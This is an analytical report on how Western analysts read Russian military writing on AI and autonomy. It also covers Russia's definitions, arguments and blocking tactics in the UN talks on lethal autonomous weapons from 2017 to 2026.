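# Western analysis of Russian military AI thinking and Russia's position on autonomous weapons at the UN, 2017 to 2025

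## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the analysts who follow Russia

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014 states have met in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional arms, to discuss whether such weapons need new international rules. Russia develops military robots and has been among the firmest opponents of new rules. It publishes few reliable details of what its weapons can do on their own, so much of what English-language readers know about the subject comes from a small group of analysts. They read Russian military journals and official statements and follow Russia's conduct in Geneva. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they have also studied the drones Russian forces use there. The best known is Samuel Bendett of CNA, a research organisation near Washington that works largely for the US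 Navy.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2023), describes LAWS much as above and adds that states have not agreed on a definition. The usual test is what people do, and when, rather than how advanced the machine is. A person steers a remotely piloted drone over a radio link, watches the camera picture and decides when to strike. An automated weapon responds in a fixed way to a fixed trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. In an autonomous weapon, sensors and software select the target, which the operator may never have seen, and the attack follows without a further human decision.

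The boundaries between these categories are blurred. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian arms control institute, places them on a single spectrum and concedes that many experts see no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous".

The same drone can operate under different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares ways of supervising the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission from search to strike. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that when the Altius finds a possible target, an operator makes the final call to attack or abort, which puts a human *in* the loop. The company's marketing describes an operator *on* the loop, who watches and can step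 in, while the drone goes ahead if the operator does nothing. If the supervisor is removed, or the radio link is cut and the drone carries on, the human is *out* of the loop. The airframe could be the same in all three cases, but the software settings and the orders of the unit that launches it would differ.

A photograph of a Russian drone, or even a captured drone, may show outside analysts what it could do without showing how its crew used it. A government can also truthfully say that its operators approve every strike while owning weapons that can strike without approval.

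Whether LAWS exist yet depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, states that they are not in widespread development. Like the Pentagon, it counts a "fire and forget" missile that homes in on a target a person has picked as semi-autonomous. But the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2026 paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls LAWS "already a reality". The Pentagon's definition, read literally, arguably covers the Israeli Harpy, which Just Security notes could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s.

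### The treaty, the consensus rule and the law of war

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. Campaigners want a sixth protocol, on lethal autonomous weapons, and often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had fielded it.

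CCW members decide by consensus, which in practice means a decision passes only if no member state objects. Any one state can therefore block a negotiation, a sentence in a report or the agenda of a meeting. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that opposes new rules on LAWS could decline to accept them. The consensus rule also lets that state stop all the others from adopting the rules inside the CCW.

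States have twice got around this by giving up on the CCW and writing a separate treaty, first to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and then to ban cluster munitions in the 2000s. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. The argument for staying with the CCW is that the main military powers are all members, so a rule agreed there would have the consent of the states most likely to build the weapons. The drawback is that those states can also block any such rule.

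International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies to every weapon, and nobody in the talks argues that LAWS would be outside the law. IHL requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, and not to attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Russia is a party, also requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break the law. Each state carries out its own Article 36 reviews and need not publish the results.

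States disagree about how far such reviews can be relied on. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an account of the 2019 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record Austria's objection that national reviews, done at each state's discretion, do nothing to build international standards. A panel of scientists said that reviewers may struggle to assess a component whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Other delegations thought reviews a valuable safeguard, and some wanted states to share their methods. States disagreed more fundamentally, and still do, about whether existing law is clear enough for LAWS or new rules are needed.

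### From informal meetings to the 2026 Review Conference

The process began in 2013, when CCW members told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the PIR Center notes that their mandate did not indicate what the outcome should be. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that members hold about every five years, made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

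All CCW members may take part in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), although its name suggests a small panel. Other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. States instructed the GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that states kept the wording broad on purpose because, after three years of meetings, they still disagreed about what the problem was.

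The main product of the early years was a list of eleven guiding principles. The GGE drew up ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and CCW members adopted the full list that November. Several restate the law. IHL applies fully to LAWS, people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command, and states must check the legality of new weapons. Others cover risk assessment during design and testing, and protection against hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology. States with an interest in developing autonomy also secured principles that attention should be given to how new technology might help armies comply with IHL, and that measures should not hamper peaceful uses. Under another principle, policymakers should not describe the weapons as if they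 were people. The last affirms that the CCW is an appropriate forum, which seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

The eleventh principle, added in 2019, deals with "human–machine interaction". It requires this interaction to keep the use of weapons lawful, but lets its quality and extent depend on the circumstances and sets no minimum. Many states wanted a standard of meaningful human control, a proposed measure of how much human judgement the use of force requires, but they could not agree on the type or degree of control. Russia was not the only obstacle. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's 2019 report. The principles are not binding, and the GGE affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions, so states with opposite aims could all accept them.

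Later mandates moved towards a written agreement by small steps. In 2019 states added work on a "normative and operational framework", which could cover anything from a treaty to a guide to good practice, to the GGE's task, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the Red Cross and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that states agreed only to continue talking. They extended the GGE's mandate and asked it to consider proposals and work out possible measures, again by consensus.

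The GGE's mandate for the period up to 2026 dates from November 2023. The UN's *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of CCW members reproduces the text. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The group had ten days of meetings a year, was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

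The GGE on LAWS revised its working draft between sessions. By December 2025 that draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon stays in the category even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand, so the definition would cover a drone that a person sends to find and destroy any tank within a given area. Russia has long preferred a much narrower definition.

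The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the published UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended without launching treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

### Why Russia drew attention in 2017

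On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told an audience of Russian school pupils that whoever becomes the leader in artificial intelligence will become the ruler of the world. Articles on military AI have quoted the line ever since. Fewer mention that he also said nobody should hold a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. He was giving a talk on science and careers for the first day of the school year and announced no weapons programme. The remark is weak evidence of Russian military policy, but it shaped what foreign observers were looking for when the GGE held its first session a little over two months later.

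Russia stood out at that session for its bluntness. According to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, it announced that it would not abide by any ban, moratorium or regulation on LAWS. Some attendees, however, put much of the blame for the lack of progress on the Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gil, who they said had steered five days of discussion towards AI in general and away from definitions.

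Two American analysts interpreted Russia's position differently. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw a contradiction. Russian diplomats maintained that there was no point discussing weapons that did not exist, while Russian companies claimed to be developing them, and the arms maker Kalashnikov was already marketing products with autonomous targeting. Bendett thought the position was "more nuanced", in the magazine's paraphrase. In his view, the Russians were unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle, and their resistance to a UN body was consistent with their insistence on sovereignty in many forums. The two readings are compatible, since a company can advertise a weapon before the military knows how to use it, and the advertising is poor evidence that the weapon works as described.

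### Who the analysts are and who pays for their work

Bendett was then an associate research analyst in CNA's Russia Studies Program and is now an adviser there. CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre, meaning a private non-profit body that works for the government under long-term contract. The US Navy is its main sponsor, and other defence agencies also commission work from it. Bendett is also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and an outside contributor to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. His CSIS biography, *Samuel Bendett*, also lists an honorary role with a US Army forecasting initiative and one as an expert on Russian military autonomy and AI for a Pentagon information centre.

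The largest single piece of work in the field, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, came out of the same programme. Bendett, Jeffrey Edmonds, Anya Fink and colleagues worked closely with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, and published a newsletter every two weeks and then a long report in 2021. The project's conclusions emphasise Russia's weaknesses in education and technology and acknowledge that it may not be a main source of innovation in AI, so they don't clearly support the suspicion that a defence ministry gets the threat assessment it pays for. The sponsor more likely influenced the choice of questions, since a navy cares more about what Russia could field, and how soon, than about why Russian diplomats argue as they do.

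European researchers have done more on that second question. Anna Nadibaidze, who worked at the University of Southern Denmark on a project funded by the European Research Council, reviewed Russia's written papers and the audio recordings of its statements at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, part of Norway's defence university college, writes on Russian strategy and the role of new technology in it.

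The war in Ukraine brought in other analysts. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, studies the software and drones of both sides. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), she and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that assigns targets to drones, because the decision to strike is moving into that software. General support to CSIS funded the paper, which had no direct sponsor. The Institute for the Study of War, a private Washington organisation funded by donations, publishes daily assessments of the fighting. It has taken money from defence contractors in the past.

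These analysts read and cite one another, and some work together. Bendett and Bondar, for example, appeared together on a CSIS podcast about drones and AI in April 2025. When several of them make the same claim about a Russian weapon, they may all be relying on one source, so the sourcing is worth checking.

These analysts all do open-source analysis, which uses only public material. They draw on three kinds. The first is Russian military writing and official statements, including journal articles, speeches and Ministry of Defence (MOD) announcements. These show what officers are debating and what the leadership wants people to hear, but they are weaker evidence of what units possess. The second is Russia's record at the UN, which consists of dated papers and speeches for which the state is answerable. Diplomats write them to protect Russia's freedom of action, however, and may know little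 about particular weapons. The third is material from the battlefield in Ukraine: wreckage, circuit boards, video and the technical descriptions that Ukrainian intelligence releases. It comes closest to showing what Russia does in practice, but most of it reaches the analysts through one side in the war, and a burnt-out computer seldom shows whether anyone approved the strike.

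## What Russian officers and officials write about military AI

CNA's May 2021 report grew out of its newsletter. From producing more than twenty issues, CNA's analysts had learned which Russian ministries, companies and institutes were doing what in AI and robotics.

CNA drew on laws and official documents for its chapter on government but relied more on Russian news reports for its military chapter, so the military findings rest on less direct evidence about the weapons. The team also warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. CNA's AI specialists helped the team interpret technical claims, but the team did not present the report as a technical review.

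The newsletters continued after the report. The twenty-third issue, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), appeared that October and still drew on Russian-language public sources. A special issue, CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), printed English versions of three articles written after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The translations are useful because the 2021 report paraphrases most articles in only a sentence or two. One of the three deals with future wars in general and another with defence against drones. The third argues that military AI is developing much faster than domestic and international regulation, and it suggests new rules. Russian diplomats were resisting new rules in Geneva at the time, so the journals do publish views that differ from the official position.

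### The count of 150 systems

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which sponsored the 2021 report, made its best-known figure public. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the center's director, told the magazine *National Defense* that CNA had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems "in various stages of development". Tadjdeh (2021), who wrote the article, described them as weapons that could one day threaten the United States.

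Appendix D of the report lists the systems in a table of 151 rows, one of which is a duplicate entry for a naval mine. A system needed only a public report that mentioned AI or autonomous activity in connection with it. CNA explained that it had "cast a wide net" to capture the breadth of Russian activity. The table therefore includes a drone for rescuing people from burning tower blocks, a disc-shaped drone for oil and gas companies and software for inspecting steel. It also includes a family of combat drones that the aircraft maker MiG said in 2019 it was working on and had never shown to anyone.

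"In development" is also a loose description of what the table contains. CNA sorted the entries into four stages:

- Basic research means that a company or military body has announced work on a technology.
- Prototype development means that someone has announced a prototype in field tests.
- A fielded prototype is one of a small number in more rigorous testing, possibly in Syria.
- The last stage covers systems that the military has accepted and that are entering production.

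Thirty-two rows list systems in the last stage, including the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone and the Su-35S fighter, whose computers combine and simplify the information the pilot sees. Another thirteen list work that is in basic research or just leaving it. CNA took the stages from announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists, and for many rows it cites only one item from a Russian news agency or newspaper.

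The table lists the POM-3 landmine as a "fielded prototype" with "autonomous target identification", but such an item may establish little. The head of the institute that makes the mine said it can distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares them with the pattern of a person walking in military gear. CNA pointed out that mines triggered by a target's signature are not new, that the reports did not make clear what role AI played, and that nobody had explained what assumptions the mine would rely on.

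The table is still good evidence of where Russian interest lay. Much of it consists of reconnaissance drones, underwater vehicles and demining robots, and relatively few entries are weapons that anyone claimed could choose their own targets. CNA itself judged in 2021 that Russia did not appear able to produce the fully autonomous combat vehicles its planners imagined. That judgement is a better guide to Russian capability than the total is.

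### The argument over human control

Russian officers discuss AI under the heading of "intellectualization", a term with no official definition. In one military journal it means the widespread introduction of AI that can perform creative functions usually considered human. A more modest description from 2008 referred to databases of expert knowledge that would make information processing more efficient. "Digitization", which often appears beside it, covers the spread of information technology in general. Journal articles usually describe the armed forces as digitizing now and intellectualizing later, but they differ on how much this will leave for people to do.

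The most senior officer to argue for autonomy was Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's Military Academy. In January 2021 he wrote in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, that the move from human control of military robots to greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. Soldiers would stop controlling a robot and start "setting tasks" for it. He also wanted self-learning systems to help with forecasting, managing weapons and making command decisions.

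Three colonels, Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov, went further in the same issue. They wrote that present-day AI systems each do a narrow job and have no common environment for working together. In their view, connected systems could find targets, choose weapons and make decisions among themselves. CNA observes that Russian writers who reason this way usually predict that machines will entirely replace people at the tactical level and the level just above it. That prediction depends on a data network that Russia had not built.

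In a 2018 article in a journal on weapons and economics, Burenok, Durnev and Kryukov worried about future systems that could set their own goals and so remove the operator entirely. They also questioned whether AI could replace a commander's judgement, because there is too little training data to teach it the resourceful, risky solutions that people find under pressure. But in the same article they envisaged swarms of drones and ground vehicles hunting enemy soldiers in cities.

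*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett 2023), a paper for the Azure Forum, an Irish research institute, sets out the argument about training data more fully. A neural network learns from examples, which in a military setting come from experts' knowledge and manuals, so its solutions will stay within the limits of that material. A commander draws on a lifetime of experience, which in the Russian phrase "does not fit into any computer program in principle". This reasoning is sound for a system trained only on manuals and past decisions. It is weaker for one that learns by trial and error in simulation, as programs had already done in chess and Go by 2018, although a battle is far harder to simulate than a board game.

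Political leaders emphasise the role of people. Yuri Borisov, a deputy defence minister in 2018 and later deputy prime minister, insisted that new technologies will not work without humans because humans create them. This leaves open who approves a strike. Putin told a conference hosted by Sber, the state-controlled bank, in December 2020 that AI weapons would probably decide future battles but that AI would never replace people. He said humans must ultimately control the systems and treat them as "faithful assistants". The conference was a showcase for Russian AI, so he had good reason to be reassuring.

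Vitaly Davydov is deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, roughly Russia's equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said in 2020 that robots would gradually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively, but that a person would set the task and keep control of the robots. Bendett's 2023 paper calls the statement "often-quoted" but gives only the first part, so its readers would miss that Davydov expected people to stay in control.

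In some statements, Russian officers and officials forecast full autonomy, and in others they promised permanent human control. CNA saw no way to reconcile the two positions, and it was not clear "where human control would end" and independent action by machines would begin. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) already appeared to be planning for robots that could act on their own.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. An officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank in a given area has set the task, as both Davydov and Zarudnitsky would want, and could call that control. Under the draft definition in the UN talks, the drone would still be a LAWS. It is therefore hard to tell what a promise of human control means unless the speaker explains at what point the person decides.

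CNA found no clear official Russian classification of autonomous systems and no rigorous discussion of the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, such as NATO and the United States have. The MOD's encyclopedia defined a "robotic system" as one that perceives its surroundings and acts both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop. The entry covers both tank destroyers and decontamination vehicles, without separating armed systems from unarmed ones. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, defines autonomous weapons by whether they can select and engage targets after a person has activated them. CNA added that the whole field struggles to define autonomy.

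The writers were much more cautious about nuclear weapons. The three colonels who discussed machines that make their own tactical decisions wanted AI to analyse the military situation for Russia's nuclear command, but wanted people to make the final decision. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", to order retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, and Russia is thought to still use it. Outside experts believe that it is only semi-automatic and that a human crew would still weigh the sensor reports before a launch. CNA infers from this a preference for keeping a person involved in the gravest decisions. The inference is reasonable, but it applies poorly to cheap drones, where a mistake has much less serious consequences for the user.

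### The debate after the invasion

The MOD announced in April 2021 that it would set up a department for AI. According to CNA's review covering the year after its report, the ministry said in August 2022 that it had created the department, while Bendett dates the opening to September. The department's job was to bring together research scattered across the ministry, its institutes and the arms industry. Bendett compares it with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and expected it to influence which projects received money. Neither source shows how much authority it later exercised.

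According to Bendett's 2023 paper, the Russian military establishment had settled on keeping people "in the loop" for now, with AI collecting and sorting information and the commander making the final decision. The MOD wrote human control into an AI weapons concept that it adopted in July 2022 and later presented at the UN. In the longer run, intellectualization would leave people to watch the battlefield, analyse decisions that robotic systems had made and monitor the issuing of attack commands. This is closer to a human *on* the loop than *in* it, and some Russian experts predicted a complete transfer of decisions to machines. Bendett also writes that as combat speeds up, an operator who formally remains in charge may have too little time to make the right final decision.

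Bendett returned to the subject a year later in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). The Russian position had barely changed. It held that humans must remain "firmly in the loop" in the near term, and that in the long term technology will first absorb and then replace their role in military operations. In practice, the Russian military wanted AI mainly to analyse data and advise operators and commanders, and to improve how drones gather and pass on information. Bendett considers this thinking consistent with that of other major powers.

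The Russian formula keeps people in the loop until the technology is ready, but it sets no dates, so a ministry that follows it can change course at any time without contradicting itself. This limits the formula's value as evidence. It shows that the military, at least in much of its professional writing, regards human control as a temporary stage, but not how long that stage will last or what would end it.

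The public debate also shrank. In 2023 Bendett found that Russian military academics had said little in public about ChatGPT and other generative AI. He thought officers had probably updated some of the arguments he cited, but in classified discussions. CNAS also reports that less information has been publicly available since the invasion. If Bendett is right, analysts can no longer see the most informative part of the debate, and they may give older articles more weight than officials in Moscow do.

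### How much the texts can prove

Some of the most important documents have never been public. In 2014 the MOD launched a classified programme for military robotics up to 2025, which is supposed to be the main plan for Russian robots in the air, on land and at sea. CNAS cites a Russian news report as evidence that the programme exists. It says that the programme "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI, and that officials have likely been revising it in light of the war. These guesses are sensible, but Bendett has not seen the document. Not having access to it leaves a gap in the method, because a programme of that kind would contain the priorities and deadlines that journal articles leave out.

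An article in *Military Thought* shows that its authors wanted to make an argument and the editors were willing to print it, but not that the General Staff agreed, that anyone funded the idea or that a unit received the equipment. Officers also have personal reasons to publish. Research degrees require publications, and a bold forecast about future war is easier to write than a report on a failed trial. Lieutenant General Sergeantov, the lead author of the first article CNA translated, is a doctor of military sciences, and both his co-authors hold the lower research degree.

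In that article, Sergeantov and his colleagues also reported a consensus among military experts that large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030, even though it appeared in the sixth issue of 2022, after Russia had begun the largest war in Europe since 1945. They may have had little choice, because the Russian government insisted on calling the invasion a "special military operation". Even so, CNA thought the article reflected much of the thinking among Russian military writers. Robots appear in it as little more than an item in a list of features that future conflicts will share.

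Some of the Russian confidence about autonomy rests on beliefs about the United States. CNA traced the sense that full autonomy is inevitable to Russian perceptions of American and Chinese plans, and the article by the three colonels shows how such a perception can form. As evidence of where American thinking on AI and nuclear weapons was heading, the colonels cited two outside commentaries: a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and a 2019 article on the website *War on the Rocks*, "America Needs a Dead Hand". They did not mention that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Groen's predecessor at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had publicly rejected the second article's reasoning in September 2019.

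Russian officers can likewise infer American plans from what Americans write about Russia. CNA attached careful conditions to its list of systems, but most of those conditions were missing when *National Defense* published Groen's figure. A Russian officer who read that article would learn that the Pentagon believed Russia had more than 150 AI-enabled military systems, and might well conclude that Washington would respond in kind. Analysts who quote Russian predictions of autonomous war as signs of Russian intent need to check whether the author was describing a Russian plan or an American one.

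Bendett calls his assessments preliminary and writes that they rest predominantly on public statements, announcements and analysis in Russian-language media, including work by serving and retired officers and scientists. He says such sources offer "a glimpse" of the debate. He also warns that the war exposed a large gap between what Russia said its forces could do and what they could do, and he expects the same to be true of AI. In his 2023 paper he writes that the public statements he cites "drove the impression" of a military on the rise before 2022. His broad findings about Russian priorities hold up well despite these limits, because they need only show what officials chose to emphasise, but claims about particular weapons need other evidence.

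Later research suggests that the Russian theorists were right about the direction of change. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds Russia moving in small steps towards autonomous decisions, particularly at the tactical edge (the units and drones closest to the fighting), where the theorists expected machines to take over from people. The process has been less orderly than the one described in the journals. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a military that adapts American, Chinese and European advances and applies AI selectively, wherever it helps in battle, without waiting for a complete concept. The missing definitions that concerned CNA in 2021 may therefore not have delayed Russia's adoption of AI.

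Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, according to Bondar's CSIS paper. They have done better than closed defence enterprises because they have more varied data and can keep testing and retraining their software in real use. A reader of military journals would tend to miss the people at these companies. In 2021 CNA could not tell whether Russia's private technology companies were joining the MOD's effort at all.

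## What Russia has argued and blocked at the UN

Since 2017 Russia has argued its position in written papers for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and, more recently, for the UN Secretary-General. It repeats whole sentences from one paper to the next, so a dropped argument or a new phrase is easy to spot. Russia can block any decision in the GGE without persuading other states, but several of its arguments are serious.

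### The case against new rules

Russia mainly argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The law restricts how people use any weapon, so an officer who sends an autonomous system to attack civilians breaks it just as one who shells them does. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) states that the official who gives a lethal autonomous weapon its task and orders its use is responsible for that use, while developers and manufacturers answer for their own decisions. Russia says it has a national system for Article 36 reviews of new weapons and opposes a compulsory international procedure.

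The PIR Center takes the legal argument further, saying that states should ban a type of weapon only when there is clear evidence that no use of it could ever be lawful, and that nobody has shown this for LAWS. An autonomous system that hunts warships on the open sea, for example, would be hard to call indiscriminate. This is a good argument against a total ban, but a much weaker one against rules on where, when and against what an army may use such weapons. The treaty proposals include such rules as well as prohibitions.

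Russia accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. In 2024 it listed eight methods of control. Some would affect an attack directly, such as limiting the types of target and the area and duration of the operation, or being able to step in and switch the weapon off. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for much the same limits, but as binding rules. Other methods on the list, such as supervising production and the disposal of parts, would not help a commander judge whether a particular strike is lawful. Russia sets no minimum, so a state could choose only the least demanding methods.

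Russia also fears that other states will define autonomous weapons to suit themselves. Its diplomats object to dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the political preferences of one group of countries. They make the same complaint about the treaty that bans cluster munitions. In 2017 the Russian diplomat Vladimir Yermakov said the treaty's definition served states trying to keep "one-sided military and technical advantages". The complaint has some basis, since the treaty exempts certain advanced weapons that carry a few sensor-guided submunitions.

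Russia's argument about civilian technology is weaker. In a November 2017 paper quoted by Defense One, Russia warned that work on LAWS must not restrict technologies that are "the future of humankind". The same software can steer a delivery drone or an armed one, but a rule about attacks does not have to restrict research, and the 2019 guiding principles already protect peaceful uses.

Russia's most ambitious claim is that autonomy could save civilian lives, because machines do not make the mistakes people do under stress. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) gives the difference between guided and unguided bombs as an example. That comparison supports better guidance towards a target that a person has chosen, not letting software choose the target. Later papers add the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical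 attitudes" to the human factors that can make using weapons more harmful. Those attitudes can also protect civilians, since they may lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako replies that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine have undermined compliance with the law. One of his main examples is a drone that a person steers through a fibre-optic cable, so it shows little about what autonomy would do. The example is stronger evidence against Russia's other claim, that existing law and a responsible officer are enough.

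Russia wants to keep all discussion of autonomous weapons in the CCW, where it has a veto. It argues that the main developers of these weapons take part there and that the convention balances humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states.

### How Russia defines an autonomous weapon

In the 2018 paper, Russia included its Ministry of Defence's (MOD) working definition of an autonomous weapons system as an "unmanned piece of technical equipment that is not a munition" and that carries out military and support tasks by remote control, autonomously or by a mixture of the two. This is oddly broad, since it covers a drone that a pilot steers throughout the flight. The definition also doesn't mention selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, which is what worries other states most.

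The words "not a munition" in the MOD's main definition appear to exclude munitions that find their own targets. The MOD did not list these among the things its definitions did not cover, which were unguided munitions, munitions that a person controls, and mines. Loitering munitions, which search for a target and destroy themselves in the strike, are both munitions and drones. Russia also opposed any discussion of drones in the LAWS talks, on the grounds that they were existing systems with a high degree of autonomy. Together the two exclusions would have kept most of the weapons now at issue in Ukraine out of the talks.

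By 2023 Russia had revised its definition of LAWS. The PIR Center quotes the new version and cites the paper in which Russia presented the MOD's concept on AI weapons to the GGE. Russia's 2024 paper defines a LAWS as a "fully autonomous" piece of unmanned equipment, "other than ordnance", that carries out its missions "without any involvement of the operator". This definition no longer covers remotely piloted drones and still excludes munitions, and very few other weapons would meet it.

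The new definition is also hard to reconcile with what Russia says about control. The 2024 paper calls for a control system that lets "a human operator or the upper-level control system" change how a LAWS is operating or switch it off. If an operator's power to step in counts as involvement, a weapon that gives its operator that power is not a LAWS under that definition. Read literally, the word "or" would also allow another machine to do the supervising.

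The MOD adopted the concept in July 2022, five months into the full-scale war, and Russia made it public at the UN in March 2023. It covers how the armed forces develop and use AI-enabled weapons. Mako describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. In 2025 Russia cited it, along with training programmes and administrative orders, in a passage on how its forces comply with IHL. The concept is useful evidence that the ministry has a written policy on human control, but much weaker evidence of how units behave, because the ministry that wrote it also buys and uses the weapons, and Russia mentioned no outside body that checks compliance.

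### What changed in Russia's position

Russia became less open to the concept of meaningful human control between 2017 and 2019. In 2017 it acknowledged that the concept could be useful to the talks, according to Anna Nadibaidze's review of Russian statements. By April 2018 Russian diplomats doubted that anyone could set criteria for how "significant" control had to be. In 2019 they dismissed the concept as resting on "purely subjective assessments" unrelated to law, and warned that some states could use it to serve narrow national interests.

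In a 2025 paper, Russia added "context-appropriate human control and judgement", predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability to the terms it considers unacceptable. Yet the same paper lists greater reliability first among its methods of control. Russia seems to accept reliability as a goal for its own engineers but not as a standard by which other states could judge its weapons.

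Russia's papers of 2024 and 2025 do not repeat its earlier claim that LAWS did not exist. In 2017 it called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion, and in 2018 it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". The paper of September 2021 had already left the claim out, five months before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war probably does not explain the change. Russia may have kept making the claim in speeches after dropping it from its papers, since its delegates were still making it aloud in August 2021 and the PIR Center was still reporting it in April 2024.

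Russia reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In June 2026 it wrote that talks on restrictions would be "premature" until states had agreed on basic terms, including a definition of AI. It has rejected any definition based only on what a weapon does, although many other states favour one, so by this reasoning it could delay the talks indefinitely by withholding its agreement. Meanwhile its diplomats have grown more confident about the weapons. In the 2024 paper they called it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform human operators, although these weapons do not exist.

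### Blocked meetings and votes in New York

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after the full-scale invasion began. Russia opposed holding most of the session as a formal meeting and concentrated on procedure. Its delegation complained that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position" and said it would block any question of substance. Because the GGE decides by consensus, this stalled the discussion.

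The General Assembly decides by vote, and Russia has no veto there. Russia voted against draft resolutions on LAWS in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in 2023 and 2024. Explaining its second vote, the Russian Federation (2024) objected most to informal consultations in New York, which it saw as a parallel process meant to undermine the GGE. It also voted against ten individual paragraphs of the draft and complained that the text dwelt on risks and ethics while neglecting possible benefits.

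Russia voted against the 2023 resolution but still submitted a paper in response to it in 2024, asking the Secretary-General to take its views into account. It has been much more hostile to meetings outside the UN. In its 2025 paper, Russia calls the summits on "responsible" military AI, which a group of Western states organises, "non-inclusive" and destructive.

### Why Russia opposes new rules

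Paul Scharre early on criticized Russian diplomats for denying the existence of weapons that Russian firms were advertising. Russia can formally avoid this contradiction because its definition of LAWS excludes any robot that needs an operator for anything and any drone that counts as a munition. This does not explain why Russia wants such a narrow definition.

In 2017, Samuel Bendett attributed Russia's opposition to uncertainty about how AI would work in battle and to concern for sovereignty. Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation now, because Russia has had years of combat experience with drones and says autonomy works well, yet its opposition has not softened. Sovereignty has held up better. Bendett connected it with Russia's wish for an international order that the United States does not lead, and the same idea appears throughout the recent papers. In June 2026, Russia argued that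 Western standards of "responsible" use would leave Western countries free to act while holding back technology in "undesirable" countries.

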